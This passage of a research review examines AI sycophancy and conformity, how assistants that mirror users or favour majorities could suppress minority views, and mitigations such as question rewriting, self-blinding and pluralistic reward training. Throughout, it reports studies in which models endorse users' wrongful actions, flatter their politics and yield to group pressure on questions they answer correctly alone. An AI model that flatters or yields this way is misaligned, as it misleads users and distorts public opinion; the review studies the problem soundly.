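This is stronger evidence of conformity on political questions than most single-model experiments provide, because the researchers varied the majority and also measured the model's own leaning. It also shows how a position can disappear from a group even when every agent would probably have chosen it in an evenly split group. But the majority consisted of other agents, not the public, and there was no user with an opinion. The agents also could not stay silent, because they had to pick one of two sides.

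Agents in these simulations see only how many others hold each position, but groups that exchange arguments can also converge. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics. They found significant conformity to the group, and agents that began neutral took on particular stances over time.

Group pressure can also lead a model to misjudge images that it judges correctly alone. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's experiment to models that can process images, using only pictures that a model always judged correctly alone. As the number of other participants giving the wrong answer rose to ten, some models almost always gave it too. The models made far fewer errors when even a small share of the others answered correctly.

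Most of the models conformed more when the prompt said that the other participants would see their answers. Shapira and colleagues found no such difference when they varied whether the user would see a reply. One possible reason is that a model may feel expected to agree with a group that has already answered, while a user who asks a factual question mainly wants the right answer. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so they do not show why the results differ.

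### Whether many models give the same answer

People who notice that one assistant leaves out a view could ask another, but this helps only if the two assistants differ. Two models can be similar in their wording, the topics they raise or the opinions they express. Their answers might both recommend a carbon tax without sharing a sentence, or both discuss nuclear power and reach opposite conclusions. Similarity in opinions contributes most directly to the loss of minority views, but topics also matter because an answer cannot express a position on a topic it never mentions.

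Much of the research on homogenization compares whole texts. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review this work in *Narrowing the Horizon* and credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with the term "generative monoculture", for model output that is much less varied than the text available for training. They also report that Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar responses to a wide range of real user requests. Wright and colleagues (2026) instead compared the factual content of answers and found that 27 models made a narrower set of claims than a basic web search returns. Peter and colleagues object that such studies measure how much variety disappears but reveal little about which perspectives survive.

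In their own study, they asked 29 models to describe, in one sentence, the best way to deal with climate change. They used 64 versions of the question and collected 50 answers to each from each model. To compare the answers by topic, they sorted the solutions in all 92,800 into 48 topics. For eight families of open-weight models, they compared the base version, which has only learned to predict text, with the versions that developers trained further to act as assistants.

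The further training made renewable energy much more common and made socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less common. The pattern was similar in four fast, inexpensive models from leading developers, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, except that these mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often. In answers about poverty and homelessness, training made universal basic income and retraining for workers more common, and reform of landlordship and pensions less common.

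In a study by Peter and colleagues, the odds of renewable energy appearing in an answer were about 45 times higher for the larger trained models than for the small base models. The study describes this as 45 times more likely, which exaggerates the change when a topic is already fairly common. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%, or roughly eight times as often.

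The prompts asked for the best solution, so a model that mentions one is usually recommending it. This brings the study closer to measuring opinions than most studies of topics are. But it did not check how many people favour each solution, so it cannot show that training removes minority views in particular. Universal basic income, for example, became more common, although it would be a radical change in most countries. The prompts also asked for a single sentence, which leaves room for very little, and the same models might mention many more solutions in a longer answer. Like Lake and colleagues' comparison, this one covers all the later training, not only preference training.

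In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models with people instead of with earlier versions of the models. They used three creative tasks: thinking of unusual uses for an object, listing words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted every text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a human text as covered if at least one of a model's texts fell within a set distance of it. As a benchmark, they measured how much of the same human writing was covered by an equally large sample of other people's texts.

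The table shows average coverage for five open-weight models at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Source of the texts | Uses for an object | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Nearly all the models' texts were close to something a person had written, so the models produced ordinary human ideas, but only some of them. Human texts that resembled few others were harder for even other people to cover, and the models fell further behind the human sample on these texts than on typical ones. In the fan fiction, the models tended to miss passages that were written in fragmentary prose or had characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

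When the models were combined, each additional one covered few human texts that the earlier ones had missed. The combined output contained more texts than the human sample but covered less. All five models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest did not consistently cover more than the smallest. However, coverage on two of the three tasks more than doubled at the higher temperature, so part of the sameness comes from a setting that developers can change.

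None of these tasks involved giving an opinion. An unusual use for a rope is not a minority view, and a model that writes conventional stories could still describe unpopular political positions accurately. The results are a reason to look for the same pattern in opinions, but they are not evidence of it.

Results are more mixed in studies that do measure opinions. The six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit all leaned the same way by default, which suggests that their opinions are similar. Yet the systems in Timoneda's audit differed widely in whether they would take a position on abortion, and the eight models in OvertonBench together covered far more viewpoints than any single model did.

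Combining models seems to help considerably more with opinions than it did with the creative tasks. Some of the gain is probably due to chance, because the benchmark has many tiny groups, and the more answers a tiny group rates, the more likely it is to give at least one a high score. Even with that advantage, nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight models' answers.

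## Effects on what people believe and say in public

A one-sided answer could change what a user thinks, how sure they are, or how many people they think agree with them. The direction of each change probably depends on whether the assistant mirrors the user or favours the majority.

In the invented country where 20% of people want to lower the voting age, the two sides' opinions should drift apart if assistants mirror each user, and the 20% should grow more confident. If assistants favour the majority, opinions should converge and the 20% fall silent.

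| Measure | Assistants mirror the user | Assistants favour the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of people in the majority | Rises | Rises |
| Certainty of people in the minority | Rises | Falls |
| Distance between the two sides' opinions | Grows | Shrinks |
| Minority's estimate of its own size | Rises | Falls |
| Minority's willingness to speak | Rises | Falls |

The two predictions about certainty differ only for people with unpopular views, as do the predictions about the assistants' answers. Convergence alone is weak evidence of conformity, because an assistant that always argued for the lower voting age would also bring the two sides closer together, by drawing the majority towards the minority.

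The last two rows apply only if an assistant's agreement also changes what the user thinks other people believe. A user might instead treat the assistant as an expert whose agreement has no bearing on what the neighbours think, and could then become surer of an unpopular opinion but still keep quiet about it.

A good test would therefore randomly assign people from both sides to an assistant that mirrors their views, one that favours the majority view, or a conversation about something unrelated. Researchers would then ask participants how many people share their view, and offer to publish their opinion under their own name. Existing experiments cover parts of this design, mostly by measuring opinion and certainty.

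### How often assistants side with the user

Much of the evidence on mirroring concerns personal conflicts rather than politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several versions of Llama. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The study measured how often the models' replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

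They report that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure fits the data only as a difference in percentage points, not as a ratio. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts for each model, which can be used to calculate the averages for the advice requests.

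| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| Reddit posts | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| Harmful actions | No comparison | 47% | 47 points |

The three gaps average 49 percentage points if the human rate for harmful actions is counted as zero. When users asked for advice, the models endorsed them about 2.2 times as often as people did, which is about 120% more often, not 49%.

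These percentages also leave out most of the replies. Human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality, so the main results include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. Depending on the model, 57 to 86% of replies to the advice requests did neither. If those replies are included in the total, the models still explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often as people did (about 25% of cases versus about 12%), but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the smaller models endorsed the user no more often than people did.

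The Reddit posts come closest to a conflict between a user and a majority. Cheng and colleagues took them from a single forum and chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, using the top comment as the community's verdict. The human rate of endorsement is therefore zero by design. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases when they had to reply with only a verdict, and in 56% when they could answer freely.

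Random guessing would also clear the author half the time, so the 51% could reflect either sycophancy or a poor grasp of the forum's standards. Testing the models on posts whose authors the forum had cleared would help distinguish the two, because a sycophantic model should clear nearly all of those authors, while a guessing model would clear about half. Sycophancy is the likelier explanation because the models favoured the user far more than human advisers did when responding to the advice requests.

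The prompt also contained only the post, without the votes or comments that showed the community's view. The result is therefore evidence that models often side with the person asking when the prompt doesn't include other people's opinions. It is not evidence that they would keep doing so if told that the community disagreed, and the Asch-style experiments give some reason to expect that they would sometimes change their answers. The top comment on one forum is also only a rough guide to what most people think, although Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used judgments from online crowdworkers instead.

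### Certainty, apologies and trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot either to defend the user's actions or to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

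On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and critical versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
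| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own disputes. Even so, one conversation raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%.

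Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person involved. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply from the assistant and in 50% after a sycophantic one. This is one of the few measures of what people say to others after using an assistant, although the recipient was imaginary and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

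None of the three experiments had a neutral condition, so the differences between groups may reflect the sycophantic chatbot making people surer that they were right, the critical one making them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had trouble creating a neutral reply because readers often took one as quiet approval. The results show the difference between the effects of agreement and criticism, but not how much either changes people compared with getting no advice.

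One possible cause is that the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did. The missing view belongs to a single absent person, but omitting it resembles leaving out the less popular side of a political question.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again in the experiments that varied tone or used live chat. Some called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought an adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it still influenced them about as much as one labelled human.

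If these preferences feed back into training, assistants will reflect each user's own views more closely. This would favour the majority only indirectly, because most users of a popular assistant are likely to hold majority views.

Many people ask assistants for this kind of advice. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys which found that nearly a third of American teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and that nearly half of single Americans under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. These figures are weak evidence of how often people ask AI about politics, since someone who asks how to handle a breakup may never ask about immigration.

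### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's political opinions. Their three experiments had a total of 3,285 participants. Unlike the experiments on personal conflicts, they included a control group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, another with a chatbot instructed to question it, and a third with GPT-4o without special instructions. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion,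 immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot moved 2.68 percentage points towards the extremes and became 4.04 points more certain. Those who talked to the disagreeable chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. These are small changes after one brief conversation. If people on both sides of an issue moved outwards by 2.68 points, the distance between them would grow by a little over 5 points. It is unknown whether the effect would accumulate over hundreds of conversations or fade between them.

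GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This result is the closest to ordinary use, so the other figures may not apply to everyday conversations. A chatbot told to validate someone's politics may agree far more than one without that instruction. However, a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect, and this one comes from a single model on a single topic. In tests described earlier, many assistants gave way only after a user had argued with them for several turns, so a short conversation may end before much sycophancy appears.

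The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, supporting facts and validation. Participants used chatbots built on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the chatbots gave facts that supported their side, while others only validated or only disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic version left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeable version did. Without facts, the two versions did not differ in how extreme people's opinions were afterward. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

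So the selection of facts matters more than flattery, at least for political opinions. An assistant with a polite, neutral tone could still push people further apart by giving each side only the facts that side likes. Users might not notice, because participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The experiments support the first prediction's claims about certainty and opinions drifting apart, but only for assistants that strongly mirror the user. They varied whether the chatbot agreed with the participant, not whether the participant's opinion was popular, so they do not establish that people with minority views gain as much confidence as everyone else. Someone who knows that most people disagree with them might discount a chatbot's praise, or might value it more because they rarely hear it.

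After using the sycophantic chatbots, participants also had inflated views of how they compared with the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These self-ratings don't measure how many other people participants thought shared their opinions.

### Assistants that push everyone the same way

Evidence on the second prediction is less direct. Researchers do not seem to have built an assistant that follows the majority and measured how its users' opinions change. The closest experiments use assistants that promote one position to everyone.

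Opinionated writing assistants are the best-known example. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured a particular stance. Its users became more likely to adopt that stance. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that a few exchanges with a politically biased chatbot also shifted people's opinions in a US experiment. That experiment measured only the immediate effect, so the shift may not have lasted.

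Both results suggest that people who use an assistant with a consistent lean would come to agree with one another more. If the lean matched the majority view, the minority would shrink. But an assistant that leaned towards an unpopular position should enlarge the minority, so neither experiment shows whether real assistants strengthen majorities. To find out, researchers would need to know which way an assistant leans on each issue and what its users thought beforehand.

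Unlike a chatbot's replies, a writing assistant's words can go straight into public view. Suppose someone with no strong opinion on a road charge accepts a suggested sentence in favour of it. Readers will count that person as a supporter. If many people accepted similar suggestions, the charge would look more popular than it is, even if the assistant had persuaded none of them.

People's texts, like those of models, can also become more alike even if the opinions in them do not. For example, a writing assistant might give supporters and opponents of the road charge the same vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to classify the positions in people's texts, and ideally survey the writers privately, before concluding that AI use makes opinions more uniform.

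Several assistants that agree may influence people more than a single assistant does. In an earlier experiment that Song and colleagues cite, people tended to conform when multiple chatbots presented similar arguments. The chatbots formed a small majority, as the other participants did in Asch's experiments.

### What people say to others afterwards

No experiment appears to have tested the last step of the spiral, which is whether an assistant's answer changes what people think the majority believes, or how willing people with an unpopular opinion are to state it publicly. A few recent experiments have studied how people talk to one another after talking to a chatbot.

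Song and colleagues had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to one of three chatbots about a social issue. One chatbot always supported the participant's arguments, one always opposed them, and one presented both sides. Each participant then discussed the same issue with another person by text.

People who had faced the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others, although they trusted it less. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable expressions with the other person. This fits the first prediction poorly, since greater confidence might make people argue harder. One explanation is that people copied the chatbot's manner. Song and colleagues had anticipated this, because people often adjust their speech to match whoever they are talking to. People may also become more confident in an opinion without expressing it more bluntly.

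With about 28 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects or overstated large ones. It also could not detect whether people avoid a topic, for example at work, because they expect to be outnumbered, since every participant had agreed to take part in the discussion.

Hruschka and Appel (2026) came closer to measuring willingness to speak. In two experiments with 1,035 participants in total, chatbots argued against each person's most polarized political views, and participants' positions became less polarized. When the chatbot used active listening and acknowledged their points, participants also felt less hostile towards opponents and became more willing to talk to them.

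That is a willingness to speak despite disagreement, which people on the silent side of a spiral lack. But the experiments varied the chatbot's manner, not the apparent popularity of the participant's opinion, and a conversation with one opponent is less exposed than a public statement. The results also raise the possibility, which neither prediction includes, that an assistant that disagrees politely makes people more willing to speak, perhaps because disagreement seems less threatening afterwards.

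Another approach is to put the AI into the group discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that contributes arguments nobody has mentioned. The study drew on Asch's finding that one dissenter sharply reduces conformity, and on the spiral of silence. It predicted that participants would raise more distinct arguments and contribute more equally. The range of arguments did widen, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. However, the additional arguments could have come from people who were already talking, so this result alone does not establish that anyone with an unpopular view started to speak up.

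### What network models imply about clustered audiences

There are no experiments on the full spiral, so mathematical models are the main way to explore how it might develop. Their results follow from assumptions about people and are not observations of them.

Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, model a network of people who hold one of two opposing opinions and decide whether to express it. Speaking has a small cost, c. A speaker gains 1 point when a contact voices the same opinion, loses 1 when a contact voices the opposite one, and gets nothing when the contact stays silent. If T is the share of a person's contacts who share their opinion, and everyone else speaks, the expected reward for speaking is

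T − (1 − T) − c = 2T − 1 − c.

This is positive only if T is greater than (1 + c) ÷ 2. With c = 0.2, people on both sides speak only if more than 60% of their contacts agree with them. A group that makes up 20% of the country can meet this condition if its members mostly have contact with each other. In the model, people respond to the local majority, which fits the criticism that national opinion puts less pressure on people than the views of those around them.

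If everyone else who shares the person's opinion is silent, the reward for speaking is

−(1 − T) − c,

which is always negative. Nobody gains by being the first to speak, so a group that has fallen silent can stay silent even after conditions improve. The same network can therefore have a vocal minority or a silent one, depending on its history.

The model doesn't include AI assistants, but a simple extension shows how they could matter. Suppose a person holds a minority view and half of their human contacts agree with them. A quarter of their exchanges about politics are with an assistant that always gives an opinion, which they weigh the same as a human contact's, and c is again 0.2. The table shows the expected reward for speaking.

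| Assistant | Others in the minority speak | Others in the minority are silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| Mirrors the user | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Favours the majority | −0.45 | −0.83 |

With these numbers, a mirroring assistant would keep a minority speaking when it would otherwise stop, and an assistant that favours the majority would make silence more likely. But the mirroring assistant could not get an already silent minority to speak, because its agreement would not make up for the missing human allies. The calculation also assumes that people treat an assistant's agreement as a social reward, which nobody has established. If people give that agreement no weight, the assistant can affect speech only by changing what they think or what they expect from other people.

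Castillo and Cozzo also simulated how clusters form when people prefer contacts who share their opinion and tend to befriend friends of friends. Social platforms encourage the second habit when they suggest new connections. In the simulations, moderate clustering helped minorities speak by giving them a supportive circle, but excessive clustering widened the differences between the groups and entrenched the majority.

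A mirroring assistant differs from a cluster of people, who can hear one another and then be heard by outsiders. The user is the only person in a conversation with an assistant, so millions of people could each receive private agreement without learning that the others exist. The model also assumes that people never change their opinions or state ones they don't hold, so it can address the prediction about silence but not the one about opinions drifting apart.

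The order in which people speak may matter as well. Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, simulated how true and misleading messages compete in a network where people censor themselves if they seem outnumbered. They compared the simulations with online experiments in which human participants passed on signals about whether a disaster was coming. Misleading messages dominated when the first people to speak spread them. When the simulation started with some people less inclined to censor themselves, misleading messages spread less, and well-informed people could become dominant.

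This model suggests that if mirroring assistants embolden a few people to speak early, the effect on public debate could be disproportionately large. However, the assistants would embolden people with false beliefs as readily as people with true ones. The comparison with human behaviour also concerned warnings of danger, where participants eventually learn who was right, which seldom happens in political disagreements.

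## Methods for keeping minority views in answers, and their costs

Developers and users can try to protect minority views by changing the prompt, the training, or the rules and tests that guide a model's development. Most methods so far aim to reduce sycophancy, but reducing it can leave a minority worse off. In the invented city where 5% of residents want to ban private cars, a sycophantic assistant would discuss the ban with those residents. Without the sycophancy, it would give them the same answer as everyone else, and if that answer omitted the ban, no resident would hear of it from the assistant. A method therefore also has to improve the answer the assistant gives when it knows nothing about the user.

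### Asking instead of telling

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. A language model turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain they sounded and who held the view. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 questions and statements, and two LLM judges scored the replies from 0 to 15 for behaviour such as flattery and excessive agreement.

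Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Part of this gap is probably built into the measure, because a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Statements with "I am convinced" led to more sycophantic replies than statements with "I believe".

The researchers then compared three ways of handling users' statements. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Having the model rewrite the statement as a question before answering cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model rewrite it cut them by about 81%. The last method may work best because the answering model never receives the user's original statement.

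None of the prompts was political, and a question can still reveal who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked their models questions, and one sentence about the asker's party was enough to shift the answers.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used 500 contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites. They added a hint to each question, such as "It is probably not the case", and measured sycophancy as

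S = log₁₀[P(yes, given a hint towards yes) ÷ P(yes, given a hint towards no)].

A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often when the user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no. Telling models not to be sycophantic had uneven effects and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had hinted at the opposite worked better. When the user sounded certain, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, so it went from answering yes about 25 times as often after a hint towards yes to answering yes almost equally often after either hint.

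The method did not help with Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users. Its score with these users was −0.35 without the method and −0.37 with it, so it still said yes about 2.4 times as often when the user hinted at no. Such an assistant would oppose a minority view because the user had expressed it, which is no fairer than agreeing for that reason. The models also had to answer in one word, so the experiment cannot show which positions a full answer would include.

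Other changes to the prompt are less promising. Giving a model a political persona had little effect on how far user signals moved it. In BenchForm, adding a single dissenter helped one model but made another less accurate.

### Hiding the user from the model

In self-blinding, a model consults a copy of itself that is not told who the user is or which opinion the user holds. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about cleaning, and always gave the model both people's full accounts. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged the dispute on its merits would back the same person each time.

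The researchers measured support in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would side with someone. Labelling an account as the user's raised support for it by 9.3 logits in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen. These effects are large even relative to the variation between disputes (Cohen's d = 1.18 and 3.42, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). Both models remained significantly biased when told to ignore which side was the user's or to imagine not knowing. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9 logits.

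In the blinded version, a fresh copy of the model judged the same dispute with the parties labelled, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model then received the copy's verdict and gave the final answer. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen followed it 94% and 89% of the time, respectively. Both models therefore remained somewhat sycophantic, though much less than with instructions alone.

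Christian and Mazor call the remaining sycophancy intentional because the models had received an unbiased verdict from the copy. But a model that gave some weight to that verdict and some to the user's label would behave the same way. Developers could avoid the problem by sending the copy's verdict directly to the user.

Removing the right information is harder. In this experiment, the researchers removed it themselves because the models seldom consulted a copy on their own and often gave it too little information when they did. In a parallel test on race and gender, GPT-4.1 left out explicit mentions of both but still used gendered pronouns in up to a third of its requests to the copy. Political clues may be even harder to remove, since a phrase such as "illegal immigrants" is both part of the question and a sign of the user's views.

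Self-blinding also takes more computing time and can remove facts that a good answer needs, such as the user's country. Its main drawback is that the blinded copy has the same defaults as the original. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit leaned left when they had no information about the asker, and blinding would give everyone those same answers.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

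Early training methods also focused on agreement with the user. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes how training on artificial examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's answer to questions with no correct answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead train a model to include several perspectives in every answer, even when the user does not ask for them. Their method has four steps:

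1. They collect social situations with at least five different perspectives on each, which serve as references.
2. They train a small model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective.
3. They fine-tune the main model on 16,000 examples, which teach it to list perspectives and then summarise them for the user.
4. The main model writes several answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

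The score in the last step is approximately

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer's list matches, and each list item can match only one. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives on the list divided by its length. The format term adds at most 0.2 for a correctly structured answer. The real method awards coverage and uniqueness in steps, but this simpler version shows what the method encourages. The table applies the simpler version to the five positions on city traffic.

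| Perspectives on the list | Coverage | Uniqueness | Reward without format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five positions | 0.6 | 1 | 1.20 |
| The same three, one of them twice | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| The same three, plus a charge on pedestrians | 0.6 | 1 | 1.20 |
| All five positions | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

Every reference counts equally, so the model gets the same reward for including the ban, which 5% of residents support, as for including the charge, which 40% support. This removes the advantage that common views have in ordinary preference training. But the reward does not penalise invented viewpoints, so the model can add a charge on pedestrians, which no resident wants, without losing any reward.

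The next table compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training. The first score, from 0 to 100, measures how well answers matched the reference perspectives. The other scores come from an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Match with references | OvertonBench, all questions | OvertonBench, political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
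| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The training helped, but the gain was largest on the test that used the same kind of references as the training. On OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 still scored slightly higher with only a prompt. Two smaller Qwen models improved by less than 0.02 on the political questions.

Longer answers are a risk because a model can cover more positions by writing more. Answers kept getting longer during training without the uniqueness term, but their length stabilised with it. The resulting models also wrote less than untrained models prompted to give several perspectives. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the match with the references from 54.6 to 43.7 in a 3-billion-parameter model on situations with five references.

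The main weakness is that a language model wrote the original reference perspectives, which people then checked. The researchers used another model to add more where a situation had fewer than five. The training cannot reward a rare position that the first model never produced, and Fu, Son and Bogunovic acknowledge that the data may still favour the values of majority groups.

### Protecting the worst-off raters

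MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps disagreements among raters instead of averaging them. It sorts raters into groups according to their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. The assistant then learns to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise the smallest of the groups' average rewards.

Suppose 70% of raters give a reward of 1 to answers that support a traffic charge and 0 to answers that oppose it, while the other 30% do the reverse. If the assistant supports the charge with probability p, the two groups give average rewards of p and 1 − p. Training that maximizes the lower average would lead to p = 0.5, so the assistant would take each side half the time. If an answer that explained both sides earned 0.8 from each group, the assistant would always give that answer.

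MaxMin would give the same result if the minority were 1% of raters, which protects small groups but also gives them far more influence per person. It would protect a group that was wrong about a fact just as strongly, and it cannot protect a group it fails to detect. The original experiments mostly concerned style, such as how concise an answer should be, so they do not show whether MaxMin preserves minority political opinions. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method from later the same year, gives more weight in training to the groups the model serves worst, without separate reward models.

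### What developers ask of their models

In its public Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be objective by default, to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, and to be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. In an account of its research on public preferences, OpenAI says it also wants them to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". A revision of the Spec in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision in October that covered memory and personalization, two of the ways a user's politics can influence an answer.

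In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions. It also asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults.

Presenting any viewpoint on request mainly helps people who already know which view to ask about. Anthropic's request for several perspectives comes closer to Overton pluralism, and limiting it to questions without a consensus reduces the risk of false balance. However, the request does not specify how many perspectives Claude should include or how to choose them, so an answer that gave only the Democratic and Republican positions could satisfy it.

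Both companies test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An LLM judge checked the answers for five kinds of bias. One of the three most common was "asymmetric coverage", which means favouring one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate. Charged liberal prompts affected the answers most. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

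OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often political responses are biased. If 1% of responses were political, for example, nearly 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and an LLM judge checks whether the model put equal effort into both. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. But Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Some of the prompts asked for one-sided arguments, so models should not aim to acknowledge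 opposing views in every response.

The US government also sets requirements, but only for the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported in October that it was not yet clear how companies could comply. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.

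### What paired prompts miss

An assistant that always agrees with the user can do very well on paired prompts. Suppose one user asks it to assess the evidence for lowering the voting age, and another asks it to assess the evidence against. It might write three strong paragraphs for each user's side. A judge who compares the two answers will find equal effort, even though each user sees only the answer that supports their own side.

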